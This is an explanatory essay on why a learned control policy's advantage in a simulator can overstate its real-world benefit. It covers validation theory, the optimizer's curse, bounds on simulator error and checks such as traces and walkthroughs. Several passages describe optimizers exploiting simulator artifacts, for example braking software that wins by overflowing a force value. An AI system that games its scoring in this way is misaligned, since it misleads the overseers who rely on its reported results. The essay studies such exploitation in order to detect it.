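# Can simulation validation show whether a learned policy's advantage will survive deployment?

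## What does it mean to validate a simulator, and what does a learned policy ask of it?

A simulator is a computer program that imitates a real system, such as a factory, a road junction or a robot, so that people can experiment without touching the system itself. Engineers have long used simulators to compare designs and operating rules, and they use methods known as verification and validation to judge how far to trust a simulator. More recently, researchers have also used simulators for reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that learn by trial and error from a numerical score. These algorithms need far more trials than most real systems can supply. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Event Simulation*, a review of the field (Belsare, Diaz Badilla and Dehghanimohammadabadi, 2022), reports that a complex problem takes hundreds of thousands of steps. The training produces a policy,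 which is a rule (here usually a neural network) that chooses an action based on what it observes. Many such policies beat the rule they would replace in the simulator, but it is much less clear how often the improvement survives the move to the real system, and whether the older validation methods can predict this.

### A dispatching rule and its two advantages

A chip factory moves its wafers in batches called lots. When a machine becomes free, a dispatching rule determines which waiting lot it processes next. First-in-first-out selects the lot that arrived first, and earliest-due-date selects the one due soonest. Both rules are policies, though neither is learned from data.

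The usual simulator for such a plant is a discrete-event simulation, which jumps straight from one event to the next (a lot arrives, a machine finishes, a machine breaks down). *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (2026) lists manufacturing, service systems, logistics and healthcare as fields that commonly use this kind of simulation. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular plant that engineers keep up to date with data from that plant.

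A learning algorithm also needs a score. The reward is a number it receives after each step, say minus the hours by which a finished lot missed its due date. The return adds the rewards up over a run of $T$ steps:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

In an invented case with $\gamma = 1$, three lots are waiting for one machine. Lot A arrived first, needs 5 hours and is due in 12. Lot B needs 2 hours and is due in 4. Lot C needs 3 hours and is due in 5. First-in-first-out finishes the lots at hours 5, 7 and 10, so B is 3 hours late and C is 5 hours late, for a return of −8. Earliest-due-date runs B, C, A and finishes them at hours 2, 5 and 10, so no lot is late and the return is 0.

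Write $J_S(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the simulator and $J_R(\pi)$ for its expected return in the real system. Let $\pi_0$ be the comparator, ideally the policy now in use. The simulated advantage and the real advantage are then

$$\Delta_S = J_S(\pi) - J_S(\pi_0), \qquad \Delta_R = J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0).$$

In the example, $\Delta_S$ is 8 hours. The question from here on is whether $\Delta_S$ is evidence for $\Delta_R$, that is, whether a gain in the simulator makes a real gain of about the same size likely.

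Subtracting one definition from the other helps to see what could go wrong:

$$\Delta_S - \Delta_R = \big[J_S(\pi) - J_R(\pi)\big] - \big[J_S(\pi_0) - J_R(\pi_0)\big]$$

The error in the advantage is the simulator's error on the new policy minus its error on the old one. Errors that both policies share cancel, so a simulator can be badly wrong about each policy's return and still get the comparison right. It can also predict the old policy's return exactly and get the comparison wrong. Suppose lot B needs a mask (the stencil for printing its circuit) that another machine is using until hour 5, and the simulator doesn't model masks. Under first-in-first-out, the machine reaches B at hour 5 anyway, and the real return is −8, exactly as simulated. Under earliest-due-date, the machine waits for the mask and finishes the lots at hours 7, 10 and 15, which is 3, 5 and 3 hours late. The real return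 is −11, so the real advantage is −3.

Published versions of this problem are much larger. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) used a small neural network to score each waiting lot from attributes such as time to due date, expected processing time and number of alternative machines. In a model of a real plant with more than a thousand machines, the learned policy cut lateness by up to 4% and raised throughput by up to 1%, compared with dispatching rules tuned by the plant's experts. On two simpler public models, the cut in lateness reached double-digit percentages. One of those public models runs for 50 simulated days per training episode, so 40 episodes amount to 2,000 days of production in each parallel copy, which explains why nobody trains such a policy on the shop floor. Each of these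 gains is a $\Delta_S$, and the paper leaves validation in the real plant to future work.

The size of a policy's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its policies raised simulated throughput by 18.0% over first-in-first-out. A simple rule, taking the lot with the shortest processing time, gained 13.9% in the same tests.

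### What validation establishes

*Verification, Validation, and Testing* (Balci, 1998) describes verification as building the model right and validation as building the right model. The standard, more detailed vocabulary comes from Robert Sargent, whose *Verification and validation of simulation models* (2013) distinguishes the system, a conceptual model of it (the assumptions, logic and equations on paper), and the program that implements the conceptual model. Verification checks that the program implements the conceptual model correctly. Conceptual model validity means that the theories and assumptions behind the model are correct and that its structure is reasonable for its purpose. Data validity means that the data used to build, test and experiment with the model are adequate and correct. Operational validity means that the model's outputs are accurate enough for its purpose across its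 full intended range of conditions.

The missing mask is a structural error in the conceptual model. The model omits a mechanism, and running more simulations will not add it. Verification cannot find the error, because the program faithfully implements a model without masks. Better data on processing times cannot find it either. Operational validation could, but only by comparing the model and the plant under a policy that makes the mask matter. Under first-in-first-out, the two agree to the hour, so a test under that policy would miss the error.

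Sargent defines a model as valid for a stated purpose, under a stated set of conditions, and within a stated range of accuracy. *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) explains the last two terms. A set of conditions is one choice of values for all the variables that define where the model applies, such as product mix, load, and staffing. The range of accuracy is how far the model's output may differ from the system's, and developers should set it before they start building the model or soon after. Sargent adds that the question of how much accuracy a purpose requires has received little attention.

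A simulation of an Air Force bomber wing, described in Law (2022), *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, illustrates this rule. It was built to compare proposed logistics policies by the share of time the aircraft were ready to fly. The analysts first simulated nine months under the existing policy and got an availability of 0.873, compared with 0.9 in the records. They accepted the difference because the wing could still meet its mission requirements at 0.873. That is a sound reason to use the model to judge whether there will be enough bombers. But if the aim is to tell whether a new policy raises availability by two points, an error of 2.7 points is tolerable only if the model makes nearly the same error under both policies, and a test under the existing policy cannot show that. The same limitation applies to a 4% gain in a factory simulator.

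Accuracy also varies between a model's outputs. In another of Law's cases, a model of a paper-pulp plant with two machines matched their real throughput to within 0.4% and 1.1%, but its utilisation figures were off by 2% and 11%. The operator of the second machine had not been following company policy. Management wanted to know whether it needed a third machine to meet its throughput target, so the model was accurate enough for that decision. A policy rewarded for utilisation would have been trained on the less accurate output.

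Sargent holds that a model is invalid if it is not accurate enough under even one set of conditions, and that passing under many sets does not guarantee it is valid everywhere. One reason is that testers can try only a small share of the possible conditions. Ten variables at three levels each give 59,049 combinations, and a thorough study might test a hundred. If the testers drew those hundred at random from the conditions of use and the model passed every time, they could say with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than about 3% of such conditions. They would not know which conditions those were, and the bound would no longer apply if the conditions of use changed. Cost also limits testing, because by Sargent's account each further increment of confidence costs more and is worth less to the user. People therefore stop testing when they have enough confidence for the purpose.

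A policy that nobody has deployed poses a worse problem than sparse sampling, because there are no system outputs under that policy to compare with the model's. Sargent's highest grade of confidence requires such comparisons under several sets of conditions. Law describes the practice as validating a model of the existing system, then modifying it to represent the proposed one, with more trust in the result the more the two systems have in common. He knows of no completely definitive way to validate the modified model, and remarks that if there were one, there might be no need for the simulation.

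### Who decides that a model is valid

Validity is a judgement that the evidence suffices, so somebody has to make it. Sargent describes three arrangements. Often the development team decides. He thinks it is better for the model's users to decide, working closely with the developers at each stage, which suits small teams. For large models, and where the stakes are high or the public must accept the results, he recommends an independent third party. This party should preferably work alongside the developers, because fully evaluating a finished model is slow and very expensive. The US Department of Defense adds a formal step called accreditation, in which the project's sponsor certifies the model for a specific purpose. Law explains that this is done because someone must take responsibility for the decision to use the model.

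He also separates validity from credibility, which is only the decision-maker's acceptance of the model as correct. A newly promoted manager at a candy factory, who knew nothing about the simulation of its packaging line, saw the animation and said "That's my system!", and the model was credible from then on. Face validity requires more, because people who know the system must review the model's behaviour and find it reasonable, but they are still judging by appearance. When one team builds the simulator, trains a policy in it and reports the gain, it is judging both its own simulator and its own policy, so the case for an outside judge is stronger than it was for the classical studies.

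### Three uses of a simulator

A simulator can be used to train a policy, to provide evidence that a policy is fit for deployment, or to benchmark learning algorithms. Each use requires a different kind of validity, and much confusion comes from calling a simulator "validated" without saying for which use.

In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) recalls advising a collaborator working on a wireless network to start by building a simulator. The collaborator objected that modelling the reflections of radio beams would be a vast research project in itself. The collaborator was thinking of what Jiang calls a digital twin (in a looser sense than the one above), a near-exact replica used to train the policy that will actually run. Jiang meant a "vibe simulator", an easily built sandbox with roughly the right dynamics, used to test whether the whole procedure of collecting data,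 learning and evaluating works at all. The policy trained in the sandbox is disposable and its $\Delta_S$ is not a prediction about the real network, so validating the sandbox against the network's outputs would be wasted effort.

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, find the same confusion in benchmark research. Some researchers want to solve a simulator, as with the game of Go, and can legitimately use anything the program allows, such as running a thousand copies at once or returning to any earlier state. Others use the simulator as a proxy for an agent that learns while deployed, which has only one world and cannot return it to an earlier state. *Position* traces four kinds of misleading conclusion to papers that do not state which they are doing. First, an algorithm looks fast because it learned from many parallel copies; in the paper's own test, PQN was much slower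 with a single copy than with 128. Second, an algorithm meant to solve a simulator performs worse than it could because its users did not think to reset to chosen states. Third, researchers tune an algorithm's settings over many trial runs and discard the failures, though a real plant would suffer the consequences of each one. Fourth, they report the score of a frozen policy with its exploratory actions switched off, though a deployed learner's score would include the losses from exploring.

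Vandergrift and colleagues set aside the case where a policy is trained in a high-fidelity simulator and then deployed on the real system, because they consider the simulator's role there clear. It seems less clear than that, since the same simulator commonly both trains and scores the policy, and it can be good for one of these purposes and poor for the other. A crude simulator with randomly varied physics may produce a robust policy even though the policy's score in it doesn't predict performance on the real system.

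A simulator can also provide evidence about a policy without being used to train it. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated scenarios from a smart-home simulator, which benchmarks use to pass or fail AI agents, in a real home under a camera. All 240 trials with lights passed in the simulator, but the camera showed 42 failures, each of which disappeared within a second as the lamps settled. For instance, a lamp was still lit when the agent checked it a tenth of a second after the command to switch off. In line with Sargent's rule about purpose, the simulator was fit for testing whether a light ends up off, but not whether it is off when the agent checks.

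### What changes when an algorithm does the searching

The running example in Balci's chapter is a traffic junction in Blacksburg, Virginia, where drivers had complained about the rush-hour wait. The analysts compared the current timing of the lights with two that people had suggested after watching the junction. They ran each timing 30 times, with 10,000 vehicles per run after a warm-up, and recorded 14 waiting times. Anyone who knew the junction could ask whether the model left out something that mattered to any of the three timings. All three also kept the junction in roughly the state the analysts had measured.

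Stöckermann and colleagues produced their factory policy differently. Their more successful algorithm draws a batch of random variations on a neural network's parameters, runs each one through the simulated plant, moves towards the average of the best scorers and draws again. No person proposes candidates or reviews the intermediate ones. The algorithm selects variations only by their simulated score, so one that benefits from an absent mask does as well as one that schedules cleverly. Even without such a flaw, picking the top scorer on an imperfect estimate overstates its merit, an effect known as optimization bias. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) counts training a policy purely in simulation among the hardest uses of a simulator.

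Searching for a better policy also changes the situations in which the simulator is used. *Memphis* (2026), a case study of a simulated task for an AI agent, adapts Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma, which bounds the gap between a policy's simulated and real scores. The bound adds up the simulator's errors at single steps, each weighted by how often the policy reaches the situation where the error occurs. If the old policy never reached a situation, errors there had zero weight in every comparison with historical data. A new policy can give those errors any weight, and training favors policies that increase the weight of errors that raise the simulated score.

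Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, used ten recorded episodes of walking to rebuild neural-network simulators that predict a four-legged robot's next state. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on recordings held back from training. Policies trained in three of them earned simulated returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, while a policy trained in the simulator released by the method's inventors earned 2.07. Singh then ran all four policies in a separate physics model that stood in for hardware. The policy with the lowest simulated return fell in 10% of episodes, and the other three fell in every episode. In simulation, the failed policies had produced states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the inventors' own walking policy. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall, and at most 0.2% of episodes in the rebuilt simulators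 ended in one.

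## Why does searching for the best policy in a simulator overstate its advantage?

In Singh's test with the legged robot, the policy with the lowest simulated return was the only one that usually stayed upright. Bad luck could explain one such reversal, but a search that keeps the policy with the best simulated score produces them systematically. The simulator's error on a policy is $e(\pi) = J_S(\pi) - J_R(\pi)$. As before, the error in a simulated advantage is $e(\pi) - e(\pi_0)$, so any error common to both policies cancels.

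The classical reason for trusting a simulator's comparisons more than its absolute predictions is that errors common to both policies cancel. How much this helps depends on how closely the errors agree. If the errors on two policies each have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the error in the advantage has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With $\sigma$ at 5%, this is 1.6% when $\rho$ is 0.95 and 7.1% when the errors are uncorrelated, which is worse than the error on either policy alone.

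Simulation engineers deliberately raise the correlation by using common random numbers. They feed the same arrivals and breakdowns to both policies, so that neither has easier conditions. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces the technique to the 1950s. It removes much of the noise from a comparison, but it does not correct the model's errors. Those errors correlate across two policies only to the extent that both lead the system through the same situations. Balci's three signal timings did so, but a learned policy may lead the system through different ones.

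### What selection does to the errors

A policy's simulated score is its real performance plus the simulator's error, $J_S(\pi) = J_R(\pi) + e(\pi)$. A point of error raises the score as much as a point of performance, so an algorithm that maximises the score tends to select a policy with a large error in its favour. The comparator was not chosen for its score in this simulator, so its error is typical, and subtracting its score removes little of the selected policy's error from the estimated advantage.

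Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every single estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true values and $\hat v_i$ the unbiased estimates. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

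$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $i'$, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The last expression averages zero because $i'$ does not depend on the estimates. The overstatement for the chosen option therefore averages zero or more.

When three options are equally good and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54. When the options differ in true value, the best one has the highest estimate more often and the overstatement shrinks, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, that paper gave an average overstatement of 0.22. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises this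 to 0.54 and attributes the error to a mistake in the original simulation.

Suppose a training procedure yields 100 policies, all equal to the comparator in reality, and the simulator's errors in their advantages are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 2%. The largest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the policy that scores highest in the simulator appears, on average, to beat the comparator by $2.51 \times 2\% \approx 5\%$.

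Next let the policies differ. Their real gains have mean zero and standard deviation $\tau = 1\%$, and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma = 2\%$ as before. Simulated gains then have variance $1 + 4 = 5$, of which real differences supply one fifth. For a policy with a simulated gain of 5%, the expected real gain is

$$E[\Delta_R \mid \Delta_S] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\Delta_S = \frac{1}{1+4}\times 5\% = 1\%,$$

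with a 13% chance that the policy is worse than the comparator. The same assumptions give the effect of searching harder:

| Policies searched | Best simulated gain, if no policy has a real gain | Best simulated gain, if real gains vary by 1% | Expected real gain of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 7.7% | 8.6% | 1.7% |

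Searching 10,000 policies instead of 100 raises the expected real gain by about half, but it also raises the overstatement from 4.5 to 6.9 points.

Independent errors are a strong assumption. Two neural networks with nearly the same parameters visit nearly the same situations and share most of their error. Smith and Winkler also expected positive correlation in practice, because estimates often share components, and noted that it reduces the curse. A correlation of 0.75 among the 100 errors would halve the apparent gain of 5%. However, a learning algorithm moves step by step towards higher scores instead of drawing candidates at random, so it can arrive at errors that a hundred random draws would almost never include.

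The shrinkage from 5% to 1% applies the remedy from the 2006 paper, which is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about the true values and choose by the adjusted value. If the prior is right, the expected disappointment is zero however many options are compared, because the adjusted value already takes all the estimates into account. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions, and this objection is serious for learned policies. A prior standard deviation of 2% would turn the 5% into 2.5%, and one of 0.5% would turn it into 0.3%. It is hard to see how anyone could choose between these priors without a record of how earlier policies performed in deployment.

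The assumption of a normal distribution also matters, because it implies that a larger simulated gain always predicts a larger real gain. Suppose instead that one policy in a hundred exploits a simulator artifact that adds 10 percentage points to its simulated gain. A simulated gain of 5% still implies an expected real gain of about 1%. But if the simulated gain is 10%, the odds are more than 200 to 1 that it comes from the artifact, and the expected real gain drops to roughly zero. Assumptions like these seem closer to how simulators actually fail, and they make a very large simulated gain a reason to look for an artifact.

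### Optimization bias, step by step

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) derives the same effect for policies trained in a simulator with uncertain settings. Let $\xi$ stand for those settings, such as masses and friction for a robot, or repair times for a factory. Each value of $\xi$ gives one simulated world, where the policy with parameters $\theta$ has expected return $J(\theta,\xi)$. The goal is a policy with a high average return over all the worlds, $J(\theta) = E_\xi[J(\theta,\xi)]$. Training can use only a sample of $n$ worlds, so it maximises the sample average $\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J(\theta,\xi_i)$.

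1. For any policy fixed in advance, the sample average is right on average: $E[\hat J_n(\theta)] = J(\theta)$.
2. In every sample, the winning score is at least as high as that policy's score: $\max_{\theta'} \hat J_n(\theta') \ge \hat J_n(\theta)$.
3. Averaging both sides over all possible samples gives $E[\max_{\theta'} \hat J_n(\theta')] \ge J(\theta)$.
4. Since this is true of every policy, it is true of the best one:

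$$E\Big[\max_{\theta} \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\theta} J(\theta).$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality, because taking a maximum is a convex operation and the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The left side minus the right side is the optimization bias. Muratore and colleagues describe it as always positive, although it is zero if the same policy wins in every sample. The winner's true score cannot exceed the right side, so training overstates the winner's score by at least the bias, and by more if the winner is not the best policy.

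In a toy example, a factory's repairs are equally likely to be quick or slow. Policy A scores 10 if they are quick and 0 if they are slow, and policy B does the opposite, so each has a true average score of 5. After training in one sampled world, the winning policy scores 10, which overstates its true average by 5. With two sampled worlds, the winner scores 10 if the worlds are the same and 5 if they differ. These cases are equally likely, so the winning score averages 7.5, an overstatement of 2.5. The average overstatement falls to 1.2 with ten worlds and 0.4 with a hundred. The paper proves that this bias never grows as worlds are added. A policy's average score over $n+1$ worlds equals the average of its $n+1$ smaller averages that each omit one world, so the highest score on the full set cannot exceed the average of the highest scores on the smaller sets.

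The three researchers use this to build a stopping rule. They train a candidate policy on one set of worlds and several reference policies on fresh sets. Then they measure how much better each reference policy does than the candidate in the worlds that reference policy was trained on, using the same random seeds for both. If an upper confidence bound on this gap is below a chosen threshold, training stops. Otherwise, it starts again with more worlds.

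The procedure is appealing because it needs no data from the real system, but this also limits what it can guarantee. The guarantee is for another world drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so applying it to a real machine requires assuming that the simulated worlds cover that machine. Muratore and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee this for a real system, and that the field has no way to estimate how a policy will transfer to a world from an unknown distribution.

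The researchers then tried the policies on two real devices, a tilting plate that centres a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on a single best-guess model had solved both tasks in simulation. On the real plate, with 40 trials per policy, they failed in all but two trials, and on the real cart they failed in all ten. Policies trained across many simulated worlds transferred in most cases. Every policy lost more performance on the cart than on the plate. The researchers suspect effects missing from their simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. If so, the real cart lay outside the distribution of simulated worlds, and sampling more worlds from that distribution would not have helped.

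### Sampling noise, parameter error and structural error

The optimization bias in the toy factory comes from sampling too few worlds. A real project has other errors as well, and it needs to tell them apart because they call for different tests. Let $\hat J_S$ be the score from a finite number of runs, and let $J_{S^*}$ be the expected return in the same simulator with the best possible parameter values. Then

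$$\hat J_S - J_R = \underbrace{(\hat J_S - J_S)}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{(J_S - J_{S^*})}_{\text{parameter error}} + \underbrace{(J_{S^*} - J_R)}_{\text{structural error}}.$$

If the developers rerun the chosen policy with random seeds that played no part in choosing it, the new average is an unbiased estimate of $J_S$, without any luck that was in the old score. Parameter error and structural error remain because they are the same in every run.

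Suppose the 2% errors of the 100 policies without real gains combine sampling noise of 1.6% with model error of 1.2% (the squares add up to 4). The winner first appears to gain 5%, then 1.8% on fresh seeds, though its real gain is zero. With enough reruns, the confidence interval around the 1.8% will exclude zero, and a report might call the gain statistically significant, which is true only in the simulated plant. The example of the three lots and the missing mask had no randomness, so every rerun would return the same advantage of 8 hours, although the real one is −3.

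Testing a policy on fresh draws of the parameters also exposes dependence on one particular friction coefficient or repair time, provided the distribution includes the true value. But new draws cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks, such as the mask, or correct one that it gets wrong, as when a simulated robot slides along a wall that would stop a real one.

Errors of this sort affected a search in an experiment with a four-legged robot. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, used a controller with only two adjustable numbers and scored it by the distance walked in ten seconds. The best controllers from ten optimization runs covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation, with a standard deviation of 55 mm, but only 411 mm on the real robot. Variation between runs is too small to explain a loss of nearly 900 mm. The researchers attribute the loss mainly to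 how the simulator models feet slipping on the ground, and add that unstable gaits magnify small inaccuracies.

The controller had two parameters, so 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation were enough to map the whole search space. The simulated map has four peaks, while the real one seems to have a single important peak. The regions where the robot walks far overlap only in a small zone around one of the simulated peaks. Many controllers in that zone walk more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, about as well as hand-tuned gaits. The search passed over these accurately predicted controllers because others that the simulator predicted wrongly scored higher in simulation.

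### How much a bound on the simulator's error can certify

If engineers could show that a simulator is accurate to within some tolerance at every step, the simulation lemma would give them a limit on $e(\pi)$ for any policy, including one that a search has selected. The version in the previous section weighted each error by how often the policy meets it, but the standard version uses the largest error in any situation, so its limit does not depend on which situations the policy reaches.

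Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let the simulator's expected reward be wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$ in any state. Let its probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon_T$ in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences. Write $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the largest possible return. Then the simulator's error on any policy satisfies

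$$|e(\pi)| \;\le\; H\,\epsilon_R + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma H^2 \epsilon_T.$$

The proof bounds the error one step at a time. An L1 distance of $\epsilon_T$ means that the simulator puts $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong states. A wrong state can change the return by at most $H$, the whole range of returns. Each step therefore adds at most $\epsilon_R + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma H \epsilon_T$ to the error, and discounting limits the total to $H$ times that.

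Take perfect rewards, a discount of 0.99 and a transition error of 0.01. Returns then run from 0 to $H = 100$. The simulator misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step, which most engineers would consider excellent. The bound is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.99 \times 100^2 \times 0.01 = 49.5,$$

or half the scale. Part of this is slack in the algebra, since the recursion charges for the same misplaced probability again and again. Lobel and Parr keep track of how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap after each step, and arrive at

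$$H - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

which comes to 33.1 for the same numbers. Nobody can improve on that without further assumptions, because they also construct a pair of systems that reaches it. In one system, a machine earns 1 at every step forever. In the other, it has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state that earns nothing from then on. A simulator that leaves out a rare and permanent failure is wrong by exactly this amount.

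An advantage compares two policies, and the errors in their simulated values can have opposite signs, so the lemma guarantees only that $\Delta_R$ is within 66 points of $\Delta_S$. To certify a simulated advantage of 2 points as a real improvement, the misplaced probability would have to be about one part in 10,000 in every state and for every action that either policy might take. No validation study of a factory or a robot comes near that precision. The lemma also assumes that the simulator and the real system have the same states, but a model without masks has no variable for the mask's position.

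Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession1 Solutions*, a set of worked exercises from a reinforcement learning course, bounds the loss from planning in a wrong model. Part of the bound is twice the largest error over the class of policies searched. A smaller class leaves less room for a large error but may exclude the best policy. A dispatching rule with three adjustable weights is less able to exploit a simulator than a network with thousands, for much the same reason that choosing among 10 candidates produces a smaller overstatement than choosing among 10,000.

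### What randomization and penalties leave in place

Roboticists' most popular defence is domain randomization, which means training a policy on many versions of the simulator. The 2021 review by Muratore and colleagues lists masses, friction, motor delays, sensor noise and camera positions among the parameters researchers vary. A trick that works at only one friction value then earns little reward, because it fails in most of the other versions. This reduces the part of $e(\pi)$ that comes from overfitting to particular parameter values. The plate-and-ball trials suggest that the benefit can be decisive.

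According to the review, Nick Jakobi, who helped pioneer the method in the 1990s, went much further, claiming that controllers that perform reliably under enough simulated noise will transfer however inaccurate the simulation is. Mouret and colleagues reply that he gave no general method for deciding what to vary and by how much, and that applying the idea often takes many experiments. Too much variation prevents the policy from learning, while too little has no effect. More fundamentally, a search can still exploit any errors that all versions of a randomized simulator share. The average score over the simulated worlds is also not a forecast for the one real plant, since nobody knows where that plant lies in the distribution, or whether it lies there at all.

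Designers can also penalise uncertain states by subtracting from the reward an amount that grows with doubt about the simulator, such as where records are scarce or where several models fitted to the same records disagree. If the total penalty on each policy were at least as large as the amount by which the simulator overstates that policy's performance, every penalised score would be a lower limit on real performance, so choosing the policy with the highest score would not overstate its performance. This pessimism is common in offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from recorded data alone. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the guarantees there depend on assumptions about what the records contain. One assumption, single-policy coverage, requires the data to cover the behaviour of one good policy but not of every policy.

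It is hard to make the penalty large enough in the right places. Several models fitted to records from the factory, all without masks, would make similar predictions about what happens when lot B goes first, so a penalty on disagreement between them would be close to zero where the error is. A penalty on scarce data would work better here, because the machine rarely takes a late arrival first under first-in-first-out. But it would equally penalize a new schedule that is better. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, observe that work on transfer from simulation to reality assumes a known bound on the simulator's error. Without that bound, a designer can only guess how large the penalty should be.

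Sylvain Koos and colleagues proposed measuring the mismatch instead. In their transferability approach, an algorithm occasionally runs a candidate controller on the real robot and records how far the real movement departs from the simulated one. From these few tests it learns to predict the mismatch for untested controllers. The search then maximises simulated distance while minimising predicted mismatch. Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting mismatch is easier than predicting performance, because a model of performance would have to rediscover the robot's physics, whereas a simple threshold on leg-movement frequency may be enough to recognise gaits that will not transfer.

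For the four-legged robot, each search included about ten real tests, one every 20 generations of candidates. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that this approach achieved 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality, whereas a search using only simulation achieved 1.29 m in simulation but only 0.41 m in reality. The method also beat optimizing directly on the robot with 20 tests and fine-tuning the result of a simulation-only search on the robot. The task was easy, with two parameters and many good solutions. A learned prediction of the mismatch between simulation and reality also has errors, and a search that relies on it will tend to select controllers whose mismatch it underestimates, so the final controller still needs a real trial.

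The approach also steers the search away from behaviour that the simulator reproduces badly, even if it would have worked in reality. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), a review that discusses the method, concludes that the model's accuracy still limits the design process. The best gait on the map of the real robot covered about 1.5 m.

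## Can inspecting the simulator and the policy expose an exploited artifact?

Trials on a real robot or in a real factory are slow and sometimes dangerous, so it is worth looking for simulator errors that the policy exploits before running one. Sargent lists many validation techniques that need no field data on the new policy. Analysts normally apply them to conditions they have chosen, but the conditions a learned policy meets depend on its own actions. The first step is therefore to log the states it reaches over many simulated runs, the actions it takes there, and how often the old policy reached similar states. States that are common under the new policy and rare under the old one need the closest checking, because past agreement between the simulator and the real system is no evidence about them.

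### Inspecting the model where the policy goes

In face validation, people who know the system can catch rules and outputs that contradict their experience, but only if they are shown the right ones. A foreman looking at a flowchart of the factory model may not notice that the model leaves out masks, but is more likely to think of the mask if an analyst asks whether lot B could really have started at hour 0.

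In a structured walkthrough, the developer explains the model to peers, line by line if necessary, while they look for programming errors and unstated assumptions. They should start with the code that runs mainly under the new policy. A trace follows one item through the model to check the logic of each step. Good lots to trace are those whose finishing times differ most between the two policies when both face the same arrivals and breakdowns.

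*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, describes a fault that a trace would have shown. These algorithms repeatedly copy the best-scoring candidates with random changes. In 1997, Robert Feldt was using one to evolve software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier, and it found nearly perfect solutions almost at once. These solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed the space reserved for it and sometimes rolled over to zero. The program scored that zero as a gentle stop. A trace of such a landing would have listed zero force at the moment of hardest braking.

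Watching an animation of the running model exposes movements that a summary score hides. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by how high they lifted the block that had started lowest. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. When he watched these creatures, he saw long, top-heavy poles that kicked off and toppled over, swinging the foot into the air. Sargent warns that viewers usually see only a short stretch of a run. If an exploit takes up 1% of the running time, someone who watches 30 short clips from random moments has a 74% chance of missing it. Picking clips from the states where the new policy gains most is better than picking them at random.

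Degenerate tests use inputs for which the right result is obvious. Sargent's example is a queue that must keep growing when customers arrive faster than the server can handle them. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to a learning task. The task was to save energy in a simulated cooling plant with no temperature limit, so the best policy was to run none of the chillers, the machines that cool the water. All three algorithms tested learned this quickly. This is a sound check on the reward and the learning code, but it provides little evidence about the physics, since any simulator in which chillers use power has the same best policy.

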